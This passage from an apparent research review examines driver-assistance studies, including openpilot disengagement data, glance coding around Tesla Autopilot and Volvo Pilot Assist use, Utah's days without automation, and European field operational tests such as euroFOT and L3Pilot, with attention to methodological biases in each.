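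Selecting cars that were still closing makes a lower time to collision (TTC) afterwards even more likely, because TTC keeps falling until braking takes effect. TTC was lower afterwards in 62.5% of all 3,827 events with measurements both before and after. Among takeovers with a valid measurement, the median minimum TTC fell from 12.8 seconds before to 8.7 seconds after, which is not an emergency. In a separate check for critical cases, TTC dropped below two seconds in 142 of 3,662 takeovers, or about 4%.

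The estimated median time until the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or TTC returned to its level before the takeover, was 2.1 seconds. This estimate is uncertain because the recorder lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 of the 2,031 cases before the conflict had visibly ended. Wang and Zhou assume that these conflicts would have ended like the others.

They also reviewed 749 events chosen for signs of danger. The car was rapidly approaching another vehicle in 43% of them, and in 11% another driver had cut in. In almost a third of the rapid approaches, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late, or didn't match them. The recordings don't include the factory system's own choice of target, so the fault could lie in the logging rather than in a failure of the assistance system to detect the vehicle.

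To get closer to the reason for a takeover, Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake once they are back in control:

**braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × (closing speed ÷ gap)**

The last term, looming, is the inverse of time to collision (TTC). At 25 m/s, with the same 30-metre gap and closing speed of 5 m/s, the formula gives about 2.7 m/s², ignoring a short delay. The researchers then applied the model to the seconds before a takeover, when the system was still driving, and asked whether the car was closing the gap faster than a human driver would have allowed.

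The odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second rose by about 20% for each extra 0.01 per second of looming, equivalent to closing 0.3 m/s faster than the model at a distance of 30 metres. This supports the idea that people step in when the system brakes later or less than they would. But adding the looming measure barely improved predictions (from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it leaves most takeovers unexplained.

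### What the openpilot logs leave out

People who install open-source software to drive their car are not typical drivers. They probably know the limits of assistance better than most, and they chose to share their recordings. The five most prolific of the 182 drivers also supplied 75 of the 308 disengagements, about a quarter. The link between looming and disengagement held in the remaining 233, which supports that result but doesn't show that the sample is representative.

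ADAS-TO has road video but no video of the driver, so a driver who braked late because of a phone would look the same as one who was watching the road and chose to wait. The clips cover only the time around disengagements, so they cannot be used to calculate a disengagement rate per mile or to see what happened when nobody stepped in. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the dataset also cannot show how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

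Pressing the accelerator ends assistance in some cars and only overrides it in others, so Wang and Zhou left accelerator presses out of the lead time. The clips also mix driving by openpilot with driving by factory systems, although each clip records which was in control.

### What a disengagement rate can show

The disengagement rate is a poor measure of distrust, because a driver who often switches the system off may still use it for most of a trip. In an invented example, two drivers cover the same 100 miles of motorway. One switches the system off 20 times, for half a mile each time, so it is on for 90 miles. The other tries it for 10 miles, switches it off and never uses it again. The first driver has 22 disengagements per 100 engaged miles and the second has 10, but the first handed over nine times as much driving. To assess trust, researchers need to know how soon drivers switch the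 system back on, and ideally what they say about it in interviews.

System-initiated disengagements per engaged mile are a better measure of system failure, provided that the definitions match. In MIT's recordings of Tesla owners, Autopilot ended its own assistance 128 times in about 112,500 miles, or once every 880 miles. Super Cruise issued a takeover request every 21 miles. This difference does not show that Super Cruise was forty times less reliable, because most of its requests ended the steering but left the cruise control on, and it issued requests when it reached the edge of its permitted conditions, such as a construction zone. A system that never detected its limits would have a lower rate and could be more dangerous. A count of system-initiated events also misses failures that drivers prevent by braking first.

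Danger is the hardest thing to infer from a disengagement. Most disengagements in ADAS-TO came with a turn, a stop or a lane change, and few of the others brought the car within two seconds of a collision. MIT's "tricky situations" and California's mandatory disengagement reports for self-driving test cars are similarly hard to interpret. The disengagement rate can also fall as danger grows, because drivers who stop watching the road stop intervening.

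## Where drivers look while assistance is on

Some researchers who coded video of drivers have found that people look away more, or do other things more often, while assistance is on, and others have found little or no difference. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which moments they coded and what they compared those moments with.

### What coders measure in a glance

Coders record the location of each glance, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel or the driver's lap, and its duration. *Searching for Street Parking* explains that, under the international standard ISO 15007-1, the duration includes the time the eyes rest on an area and the quick movement that brings them there. That study excluded glances shorter than 100 milliseconds, which may not be real looks. Total eyes-off-road time is the sum of the durations of all off-road glances in a period.

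Studies often count glances longer than two seconds separately, because drivers who spend the same total time looking away can behave very differently. Suppose one driver looks away twelve times in a minute for 0.75 seconds each, and another looks away three times for 3 seconds each. Both have their eyes off the road for 9 seconds, or 15% of the time, but only the second driver takes any glances longer than two seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 58 metres in two seconds. The threshold is a convention, and a glance of 2.1 seconds is hardly more dangerous than one of 1.9.

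The results also depend on what counts as "off-road". In the Model 3 study, Mueller and colleagues counted glances at mirrors and side windows as on-road, and put glances at the central screen in a separate category. Other researchers count only glances at the view ahead as on-road, so checking the mirrors more often makes a driver look less attentive.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of supervision. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and Strayer and Cooper report that drivers in their Utah study became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got used to the assistance. A driver can also look away from the road to check on the system. Drivers with similar gaze patterns may still drive differently. *Isolating the effect of off-road glance duration* describes an experiment that kept visual attention similar between a head-up and a head-down display, and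 found that display type and the driving environment still affected driving. Gaze data are better evidence that a driver could not have seen something than that the driver understood it.

### The MIT model of glances around takeovers

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 periods of highway driving in which the driver switched Autopilot off and nothing critical was happening. They used Bayesian mixed models to estimate how long each glance lasted and where the driver looked next. These models give each driver a separate baseline and produce a range of plausible values for every estimate.

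Together, the two parts of the model can simulate a driver's glances. The simulation starts with a location, such as the road, and draws a duration from the distribution for that location. It then draws the next location using the estimated probabilities of moving from one location to another, and repeats these steps until it has filled the period. The simulated glances matched the observed pattern across drivers, which is evidence that the model describes these 290 epochs well, though it may not describe other kinds of driving.

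Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than after the driver took over. Glances down or at the centre console were the most frequent and the longest, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. Drivers looked at mirrors and other places relevant to driving less often than in manual driving. They didn't make up for this by looking at the road for longer at a time.

A simple case shows why that matters. If a driver alternates between looking at the road and looking away, then

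**share of time off-road = mean off-road glance ÷ (mean off-road glance + mean on-road glance)**

As an invented example, if off-road glances average 0.8 seconds and on-road glances average 4 seconds, the driver spends 17% of the time looking off the road. If off-road glances lengthen to 1.2 seconds and on-road glances stay the same, that share rises to 23%. On-road glances would then have to average 6 seconds to bring it back to 17%.

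The matching figure for manual driving was 4%, according to Ulitskaya's Cars.com article *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* (2021). (The article describes the 290 epochs as 290 "subjects".) The share of glances above a threshold can grow much faster than the length of a typical glance. For example, if the logarithms of glance durations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, the share of glances over two seconds rises from 4% to 22% when the median glance lengthens by 80%, from 0.70 to 1.26 seconds.

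Cars.com also reports that in studies of other cars from 2013 and 2018, "just 8-11% of glances" were down or at the centre controls for more than two seconds. Read literally, that is a share of all glances, whereas the 22% is a share of only the glances in those directions. If 40% of a driver's glances went in those directions, 22% of them would be about 9% of all glances, which is within the range for the other cars. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Autopilot distracts drivers more than competing systems do.

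### Why the seconds after a takeover are a poor baseline

Drivers often take over to leave the highway, change lanes or slow down for traffic, all of which require looking at the road and mirrors. They are therefore probably more attentive just after taking over than in ordinary manual driving. If drivers look down 15% of the time in ordinary driving, with or without Autopilot, but only 8% of the time just after taking over, then comparing Autopilot driving with the manual driving that follows it will make Autopilot appear to nearly double inattention, even though it has no effect.

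The seconds before a takeover are unusual too, because a driver who is planning to take the wheel may already have put down the phone. In that case, the 22% is lower than it would be in the middle of a long assisted stretch, which makes the gap look too small. The other bias makes the gap look too large, and it isn't possible to tell from these epochs which is stronger.

Comparing random samples of assisted and manual driving on the same roads would be fairer. Russell and colleagues came close to this in Washington and found no significant difference in eyes-off-road time during side tasks. It would also help to code where drivers look in the seconds before and after they switch the assistance on. If they look away more as soon as the car starts steering, and the road hasn't changed, the takeover can't be the explanation.

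### Four weeks in a Volvo

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) recorded ten people driving Volvo S90s to see whether they became complacent over time. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were, compared with manual driving, to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

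In 2024, Reagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 29 S90 drivers. Group A, the original sample, drove before the two software updates, group B between them, and group C after them. Coders recorded when drivers had their hands off the wheel and when they did "visual-manual" tasks, which occupy a hand and often the eyes, such as texting, eating and grooming. They did not code glances. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on these tasks on limited-access roads at over 25 mph.

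| Group and fortnight | Manual | Cruise control alone | Pilot Assist | Hours on Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, second | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, first | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, second | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, first | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, second | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

With Pilot Assist on, the share of time spent on side tasks more than tripled in groups A and B, but these figures come from little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% is a total of about nine minutes of tasks among ten people. In group A, phone handling with Pilot Assist on rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time. In one hour, 6.3% is less than four minutes, or about seven episodes of average length. The confidence interval for group A's overall increase ranges from a slight decrease to an elevenfold rise in the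 odds.

Use also fell in the second fortnight, so the average may have risen because the careful drivers stopped using the system. If a careful driver uses Pilot Assist for an hour and spends 5% of that time on side tasks, while a careless one uses it for half an hour and spends 25%, the pooled figure is 11.7%. If the careful driver then stops using it, the figure rises to 25%, although neither driver has become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers who tried the system cautiously and then abandoned it probably accentuated the differences in the original sample.

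Group C, which supplied 82% of the Pilot Assist hours, did about twice as many side tasks with the system on as in manual driving, right from the start. Nearly all of the gap in the first two weeks came from phones and in-car controls, which occupied 24.2% of the time with Pilot Assist and 7.7% without. But drivers manipulated a phone for only 0.8% of their time on Pilot Assist. Much of the remaining phone and control time was probably spent just holding a phone, which group C did for 9% of all its driving time. A driver holding a phone is less ready to steer but may still be watching the road.

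The researchers conclude that drivers "show reliably less attention to the road" with these versions of the system. In the second fortnight, side tasks were more common with Pilot Assist than in manual driving in all three groups, but the difference was statistically clear only in group B. Side tasks in manual driving also increased in groups A and C, so some of the change over time may come from drivers getting used to the car. The trial is some evidence that people do more side tasks with partial automation, but it can't show how much longer they look away.

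### Learning how Autopilot's reminders work

In the Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot's reminders began with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen, which could last about 15 seconds. If the driver still hadn't turned the wheel slightly, the car added tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
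| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Epochs with hands on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers set off more first-stage reminders but let fewer of them escalate. The researchers think drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders became unpleasant. Reminders also got shorter, but drivers were no quicker to put a hand on the wheel. They may instead have learned other ways to end a reminder, such as using a scroll button on the wheel, nudging the wheel with a knee, or pressing harder with a hand that was already there.

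Drivers' behaviour changed more than the 26% rise in first-stage reminders suggests. Early on, most reminders went to people who had their hands on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Multiplying the rates in the table by the share of epochs that began with hands off the wheel gives roughly 52 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 189 in the fourth. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

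The change in their gaze is harder to interpret. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, but the share spent looking at the central screen fell by 8. By subtraction, they looked at the road and mirrors almost as much as before. Time on non-driving activities also rose by 9 points. Drivers were supervising less by the fourth week if their early glances at the screen were checks on Autopilot, but had swapped one distraction for another if they were exploring the menus of an unfamiliar car.

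The mix of moments in the sample also changed. Drivers were far more likely to have their hands off the wheel when a reminder came in week 4, and drivers with their hands off the wheel may be busier with other things in any week. Mueller and colleagues also had no manual driving for comparison, so they can't separate growing trust in Autopilot from growing familiarity with the car. They acknowledge that their drivers were new to both.

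The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. While a first-stage reminder was showing, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 77% to 56% as they looked at the screen, then rose to 74% afterwards. Reminders lasted three seconds on average, so drivers looked away for about 0.6 seconds more during each one.

Lockouts became rarer, but this trend largely reflects the one driver who had most of them. The researchers take it as evidence that lockouts deter misuse, which is plausible. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds at least once, so they may not have understood the message. In eight of the nine lockouts where coders could see the driver's hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. A rule about hands can't prevent such failures to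 respond to the car, because these drivers were already touching the wheel.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, said that drivers who learn that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that. The hand data support his claim. This study can't show whether a reminder based on gaze would work better or would only teach people to glance up at intervals.

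### Days without automation in Utah

Drivers choose when to use the assistance, a problem that recording more driving won't solve. Strayer and Cooper's team at the University of Utah removed that choice on one randomly selected workday a week, when drivers were not to use the automation. The thirty participants, who had no experience of Level 2 systems, each commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five models from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. For each day without automation, the team also coded a day with similar weather on which the driver could choose whether to use it. Coders first watched the video with tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so that it wouldn't influence their judgement.

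This let the researchers compare automated driving both with stretches that drivers chose to drive manually and with days when the automation was unavailable.

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with chosen manual driving | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No significant difference |
| All side tasks combined | More | No significant difference |
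| Texting | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

The Utah drivers used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they had less opportunity to text and less chance of getting drowsy. Without that information, the middle column, which is all that most naturalistic studies have, would have suggested that automation makes drivers tired and distracted.

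Drivers' choice of when to use the automation could produce this pattern by itself. When drivers could choose, the automation was on for 124 of the 161 coded hours (77%). Suppose they used it on all the easy stretches and no others, and texted for 4% of the time on easy stretches and 1% on hard ones, whether or not the automation was on. They would text for 4% of the time with automation on, 1% in chosen manual driving, and 3.3% on a day without automation. The Utah team also found that the figure for days without automation fell between the other two for fatigue, texting and side tasks as a whole.

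The same example shows that driving on a day without automation is not a perfect match for assisted driving, because it includes the hard stretches. It would be better to compare all the driving on days with and without automation available, which would show whether having it increases texting overall, regardless of where drivers choose to use it.

A finding of no significant difference among 30 people also leaves room for a modest effect. The team encouraged drivers to use the automation and coded only their interstate commutes. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here against the view that automation itself causes most of the extra distraction. It is less reassuring about safety, because if drivers text more while the system is steering, a system failure is about as dangerous whether they picked up the phone because of the automation or because the road was easy.

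Like the Model 3 drivers, the Utah drivers received more warnings from their cars as the weeks passed. They also used their phones more, but the increase was similar with and without automation. The rise in other activities that Mueller and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to people relaxing in a borrowed car.

The Utah team also measured mental workload and attention on controlled drives before and after the commuting period, with a researcher in the car. They recorded brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and gave drivers a detection response task, in which people react to small signals unrelated to driving. Neither measure depended on where the driver was looking. The behavioural results suggested that drivers at first paid more attention to the road with automation than without it, but that after six to eight weeks their attention with automation had fallen on the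 simpler of two highways. The EEG showed no drop in attention or workload.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | What coders examined | Comparison | Main result with assistance on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morando and colleagues | Glances around takeovers | Manual driving just afterwards | Longer off-road glances |
| Reagan and colleagues | Side tasks and hands on freeways | Manual driving, and earlier weeks | More side tasks in some groups and weeks |
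| Mueller and colleagues | Glances, hands and tasks around reminders | Earlier weeks on Autopilot | More time with hands off and on other activities |
| Strayer and Cooper | Tasks and fatigue on commutes | Chosen manual driving, and days without automation | More tasks than in chosen manual driving only, apart from the radio |
| Russell and colleagues | Glances and tasks in random clips | Clips with no feature active | No significant difference |

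Much of the variation in these findings comes from which moments of driving the studies coded and what manual driving they used for comparison. The clearest increase in long glances comes from the seconds around takeovers, when drivers in manual control are probably most attentive. Studies that sampled more ordinary driving, or controlled when people could use the system, found smaller differences or none.

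Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, fitted distributions to eye-tracking data from manual driving and from driving with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Where drivers looked depended closely on whether they were following another car and on the light, as well as on the automation. A study that records assisted driving mostly on open roads in daylight, and manual driving mostly in evening traffic, will mix the effects of automation with those of traffic and light.

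The effect of experience is harder to assess because no study here followed drivers for more than eight weeks. Warnings increased in both the Tesla and Utah studies, which is fairly good evidence that people learn to tolerate them. The evidence that drivers look away more with practice is much weaker. Volvo's group C did many side tasks from the start, after training that stressed the system's benefits, while groups A and B did few at first. Training could explain that difference, but so could a few habitual phone users in a group of nine.

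The design of a system affects whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. The Volvos asked drivers to hold the wheel, and no group had their hands off it for more than 6.2% of their time on Pilot Assist in any two-week period. The Model 3s also required hands on the wheel, but drivers had them off for 48% of the 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder, though those moments over-represent hands-off driving. For Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, Gershon and colleagues found that the figure was 78% before a takeover request.

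The Cadillac drivers still looked at the road for 80% of the 10 seconds before those requests. Model 3 drivers looked at the road, mirrors or windows for 77% of the time before first-stage reminders. Super Cruise's camera may have kept drivers looking at the road while their hands were off the wheel. But researchers chose the two samples differently, and Super Cruise worked only on mapped highways, so the similar percentages don't show that monitoring gaze cancels out the effect of taking hands off the wheel.

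Those Cadillacs were 2018 models. None of these studies recorded glances in a hands-free system sold in 2025 or 2026, although other studies may have. Newer systems cover more roads and can change lanes, which leaves drivers less to do, and their camera monitoring may be stricter. These changes could have opposite effects on attention, so the 80% is not a reliable estimate for current cars.

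## European field tests from euroFOT to L3Pilot and Hi-Drive

European researchers had withheld driver assistance years before the Utah team did, and for much longer. In the euroFOT project, which ran from 2008 to 2012, people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control typically drove it for three months with the function disabled, and then used it as they liked. This design, called a field operational test, can show how a system changes someone's driving, which is hard to learn from owners who have had the system since the first day. Later European projects tested more automated prototypes, which provide much less evidence of how much driving people choose to hand over.

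### How a field operational test works

The standard European guide to field operational tests is Connected Automated Driving's *FESTA Handbook* (2024), an online copy of a manual that researchers wrote in 2008 and last revised in 2021. It defines such a test as a study that evaluates a function under normal operating conditions to identify its real-world effects.

Participants in a field operational test normally drive their usual trips without an experimenter, as in a naturalistic driving study. But the researchers control access to the function being tested so that they can compare driving with and without it.

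In the baseline phase, the function may run and collect data, but it gives the driver no signals and appears to be off. In the treatment phase, the researchers turn it on, and it is either active all the time or under the driver's control. Adaptive cruise control is under the driver's control, so "treatment" means only that it is available, even if the driver never uses it.

To plan a test, researchers choose a function, turn research questions about it into hypotheses, and decide which performance indicators and sensors they need. Each hypothesis must propose a mechanism linking a cause to an effect and predict the direction of the change. Researchers must also agree on the indicator beforehand, which makes it harder to choose one later because it gives a favorable result. After the test, they use the recordings to calculate the indicators, test the hypotheses, and finally estimate the costs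 and benefits for society.

### From a research question to an indicator

In *Final Report*, Kessler, Etemad and colleagues (2012) work through an example from euroFOT about forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is about to run into the vehicle ahead.

1. The research question is whether the warning influences traffic safety. Nobody can test this until they have defined "influences" and "safety".
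2. A first hypothesis is that the warning reduces the number of accidents. But accidents are so rare that a test would need far too many cars and years.
3. Incidents are more common, so the second version predicts fewer incidents. There is no agreed definition of an incident, however.
4. The third version therefore counts hard braking, defined as deceleration of more than 4 m/s².
5. "Fewer" needs a comparison, so the fourth version adds "relative to a baseline", meaning driving without the warning.
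6. People also brake hard for red lights, which the warning isn't designed for. The final version counts only hard braking when the vehicle ahead brakes.

The final hypothesis largely determines what equipment is needed. The car has to record speed or acceleration, and the researchers need a way to tell that the vehicle ahead has braked.

The indicator also has to account for how far people drove. If a driver brakes hard 12 times in 3,000 km of baseline driving and 18 times in 9,000 km with the warning available, the count rises but the rate halves, from 0.4 to 0.2 per 100 km.

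Each step makes the question easier to answer but less directly about safety. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the researchers on the 100-Car study could not reliably identify near-crashes from hard braking alone. Restricting the question to cases where the vehicle ahead is braking helps, but a driver who brakes hard and early may be safer than one who brakes gently and late. The project also had about 100 hypotheses. Even if none of the functions had any effect, testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five "significant" results.

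### What 35 million kilometres contained

euroFOT put 980 vehicles on the road, with centres in France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. It covered adaptive and ordinary cruise control, speed limiters, navigation systems, a fuel-efficiency adviser, and warnings for forward collisions, lane departure, blind spots and sharp curves. None of these systems steered the car, so euroFOT offers no evidence on the Level 2 systems in the American studies.

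Kessler and colleagues give a total of around 35 million km (their introduction has 32 million). Their breakdown by site shows how little of this was car driving with a recorder on board:

| Vehicles | Distance driven | Used in statistical analysis | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, Germany and Sweden | 21.9 million km | 4.2 million km | Vehicle signals, some video |
| Cars, France, Germany and Sweden | 5.0 million km | 4.2 million km | Vehicle signals, some video |
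| Fiat fleet, Italy | 8.0 million km | 8.0 million km | Questionnaires only |

The main results on adaptive cruise control come from a still smaller dataset of 1.35 million km, driven by 174 car drivers and 53 truck drivers. Motorways account for 95% of that distance. The urban results come from 64 car drivers, who covered 8,521 km in the treatment phase, or about 130 km each.

The team also compromised on the length of the baseline. Simulations before the test had led to a recommendation of at least 120 drivers per site and a baseline as long as the treatment phase. They also suggested that recording 120 drivers for six months could reveal an effect that recording 60 drivers for a year would miss, for the same reason that American studies use drivers as the unit of inference. But the participants had paid for these functions, and the team thought it unreasonable to withhold them for half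 the study, so it limited the baseline to a quarter of the time, usually three months out of twelve.

### Half of motorway kilometres on adaptive cruise control

*Behavioral Changes and User Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, by Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein, provides the best European figure for use. Once adaptive cruise control was available, drivers used it for 49.4% of their motorway kilometres. German dealers recruited the drivers, who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning. Ninety-eight of them drove 1.95 million km over twelve months.

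The German figure is somewhat higher than the 40% of freeway miles for which Americans used cruise control in borrowed Range Rover Evoques. This is unsurprising, because the German drivers had chosen a car with the function and had months to get used to it. Neither figure includes steering assistance. The German figure reflects technology from around 2008 and covers only motorway driving, so the share of all kilometres was almost certainly lower.

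The German cars had no cameras, so the recording was unobtrusive, but researchers could not be sure who was driving. If a buyer's husband or daughter drove the car without using cruise control, those kilometres were counted as the buyer's own driving without it. Kessler and colleagues list this problem among the project's lessons.

Benmimoun and colleagues found that time with adaptive cruise control active was 31% higher in the last months than in the first, and the frequency of activation was 53% higher. If both figures are relative to total driving time, as the project's indicator definitions suggest, the average activation became about 14% shorter (1.31 ÷ 1.53 = 0.86). Drivers may have started by using the function on long, easy stretches and later used it in traffic that interrupted it more often. In the questionnaires, they did not report having changed their habits.

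The growth may be partly seasonal, since the first and last months fell at different times of year and no parallel group drove without the function. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that four weeks are enough. Russell and colleagues saw no change in use over four weeks in Washington, but they could easily have missed a change this slow.

### Longer headways and less hard braking

When drivers used adaptive cruise control, hard braking became rarer and time headway, the time a car would need to cover the gap to the vehicle in front, increased. The table uses figures from Kessler and colleagues to compare motorway driving with the function active against the baseline.

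| Indicator | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time headway | +16% | +5% |
| Headways under 0.5 seconds | −73% | −54% |
| Harsh braking | −67% | −37% |
| Incidents detected from the vehicle's motion | over −80% | −36% |
| Incidents checked on video | over −30%, not significant | −14%, not significant |

Very short headways became less common partly because drivers could not set the cruise control to follow closer than the law allows. At 116 km/h, a half-second headway is only 16 metres. The fall is useful evidence that the device kept its distance, but it doesn't show that drivers became more careful.

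The two rows on incidents should make readers cautious. An algorithm that searched for incidents in the German cars' movements found over 80% fewer. When people checked events on video, the reduction was much smaller and could have been chance. The fleets and the methods both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. But an algorithm that detects abrupt movements will find fewer of them whenever a machine is controlling the speed smoothly, even if the danger hasn't fallen by as much.

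Benmimoun and colleagues recorded fewer than four accidents, far too few to compare, so the project had to extrapolate to crashes from data on headways and braking. Kessler and colleagues estimate that the two functions could affect 2.2% to 5.7% of injury accidents on motorways if every car in the EU had both, but warn that this estimate depends on many assumptions.

### Did the baseline deal with drivers' choice?

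Drivers tend to switch assistance on when the road is easy. Comparing against the baseline phase avoids this bias only if researchers use the whole treatment phase, including the driving people still did themselves. If they use only the periods when the function was active, the treatment data will tend to over-represent easy roads.

The average speeds of the cars show how large that choice was. All these figures are from the treatment phase:

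| Road | Adaptive cruise control active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 116 km/h | 101 km/h |
| Rural | 84 km/h | 57 km/h |
| Urban | 59 km/h | 37 km/h |

Average speed in town was 59% higher with adaptive cruise control active because drivers used it on clear, fast roads and switched it off in queues and at junctions. Over the treatment phase as a whole, average speed on motorways and urban roads was less than 0.4% lower than in the baseline. Anyone who looked only at driving with the function active would have greatly overestimated the size of the effect and got its direction wrong.

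The 67% fall in harsh braking comes from driving with the function active, so it needs the same scrutiny. Benmimoun and colleagues matched the baseline and treatment as far as they could for road type, weather, light and traffic. They found no such fall in the treatment phase when the cruise control was off, and concluded that the cruise control was responsible rather than the collision warning. That is plausible, but drivers had judged the periods with it off unsuitable for cruise control, so those periods would probably have contained more hard braking anyway. Traffic volume was what the matching most needed, and Kessler and colleagues say that a single front radar could not yet estimate it reliably.

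A rough figure for the whole treatment phase is easy to work out. If harsh braking fell by 67% on the 49.4% of motorway kilometres with the function active, and did not change on the rest, the overall reduction was

**0.494 × 67% ≈ 33%**

The result is similar for collision warnings. The German cars issued 0.31 warnings per 100 km with the cruise control active. Without it, they issued 1.53 in one phase and 1.80 in the other. Benmimoun and colleagues put the reduction with the cruise control active at about 80%. Combining the two treatment rates in the same proportions gives a reduction of 30% to 50%, depending on which of the higher rates belongs to the baseline. Both figures are valid, but the smaller one is closer to what a buyer would experience over a year of motorway driving.

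Cars used 2.77% less fuel on motorways with the cruise control active. The researchers multiplied this by the 49.4% share of kilometres driven with it active to get an overall saving of 1.37%. A system's overall effect therefore depends on the share of kilometres for which drivers engage it.

Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers still need better methods for studying functions that people use voluntarily. The French site, for example, collected over 500,000 km of driving data, but some of its more complex hypotheses concerned combinations of road, traffic and use so rare that less than 1% of the data could be used to test them.

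### A baseline that always came first

Another weakness is that the baseline came before the treatment phase for everyone. A car bought in December would spend winter in the baseline and then spring, summer and autumn in the treatment phase, so a drop in harsh braking could be partly due to the weather. The planners had recommended a small control group to catch such effects, and some sites used separate groups of drivers instead, but many comparisons had only a baseline followed by treatment.

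New owners were also getting to know their cars during the baseline, which matters for the most striking result on attention. euroFOT's *SP6 D6.4 Final results* reports that car drivers using adaptive cruise control and collision warning were three times more likely to do visual side tasks in normal driving, such as reading a map or looking at a passenger. The difference disappeared during incidents. The researchers infer that drivers put these tasks aside when traffic required it.

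They may be right, though drivers' choice of when to use cruise control could also explain the increase in side tasks, as it may have in Utah. Familiarity with the car could add to the difference. Finding no change in incidents is also weak evidence when incidents are few. Truck drivers showed no increase in side tasks, which fits the idea that the effect depends on driving conditions as much as on the function.

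UDRIVE, a later European naturalistic driving study, did not assign drivers a treatment, so any comparison driving had to come from times when drivers chose not to use a system. The treatment phase of euroFOT was also naturalistic, since drivers received no instructions on when to use the functions, but euroFOT also had three months of driving without the functions for comparison.

### L3Pilot and the move to prototypes

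When European researchers turned to automated driving, they began to study the car more than the driver. Connected Automated Driving's *The FESTA Methodology* describes the same shift in the FESTA handbook, which had centred on how drivers change their behaviour. It also reports that nobody maintains the handbook any longer and that European projects now follow its successor, the Common Evaluation Methodology.

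L3Pilot applied the FESTA method to Level 3 functions for motorways, city streets and parking before customers could buy them. The questions in L3Pilot's *Pilot Evaluation Results* (2021) include how the automated function behaves, how accurately it drives, and how it affects speed, energy use and the frequency of near-crashes. The researchers studied users separately, with questionnaires and video.

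A baseline is harder to define for such cars than it was for euroFOT. Ordinary new cars already have many assistance systems running, so "without automation" could mean anything from fully manual driving to Level 2. A Level 3 function that keeps a longer headway than a manual driver may keep about the same headway as a driver using adaptive cruise control. Connected Automated Driving's *Acquired or derived data* therefore calls for documenting the state of every system in the baseline as well.

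Carmakers had reason to be nervous about the comparison, because recordings that show how automation performs also show whose performs worst. The project's partners used a common data format so that they could run the same analysis on recordings from different cars, and they pooled the resulting indicators so that none could be traced to one manufacturer. Pooling made it possible for competitors to cooperate, but it also made the results less informative. For example, if one company's prototype hands back control every 100 km and drives 9,000 km, while another's does so every 10 km and drives 1,000 km, the pooled average of one handover every 53 km is wrong for both cars.

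The safety assessment also avoided singling out a manufacturer. Fahrenkrog, Olleja and colleagues (2021) simulated a generic "mature" motorway function instead of any company's product. It drove at up to 130 km/h with a time gap of 1.6 seconds (58 metres at that speed), obeyed speed limits and never overtook on the right. This is a reasonable way to estimate what such a function would do while it was driving, but it doesn't show whether people would let it drive. The Subaru drivers in the Virginia Tech recordings often used Level 2 well above the speed limit, and some people like them might well refuse to use a system that won't speed.

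### Why prototype tests can't measure choice

The people in L3Pilot's cars were trained drivers, or participants with a trained driver beside them, as is usual with prototypes. They were not owners on their way to work. To see what this does to the evidence, it helps to split the share of driving handed over into two parts:

**share of km engaged = share of km where the function is available × share of those km on which the driver engages it**

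A pilot can measure how much of the driving a function is able to do, at least on the pilot's chosen routes. It can also show how the function handles a merging lorry, how smoothly it brakes, and how quickly and how well a participant takes over. But the test plan largely determines how often drivers use the function when it is available. A trained driver whose job is to collect automated kilometres will engage it wherever it works. If it works on 60% of the route, the pilot will record 60% of the driving as automated. An owner who used it only half the time it was available would reach 30%.

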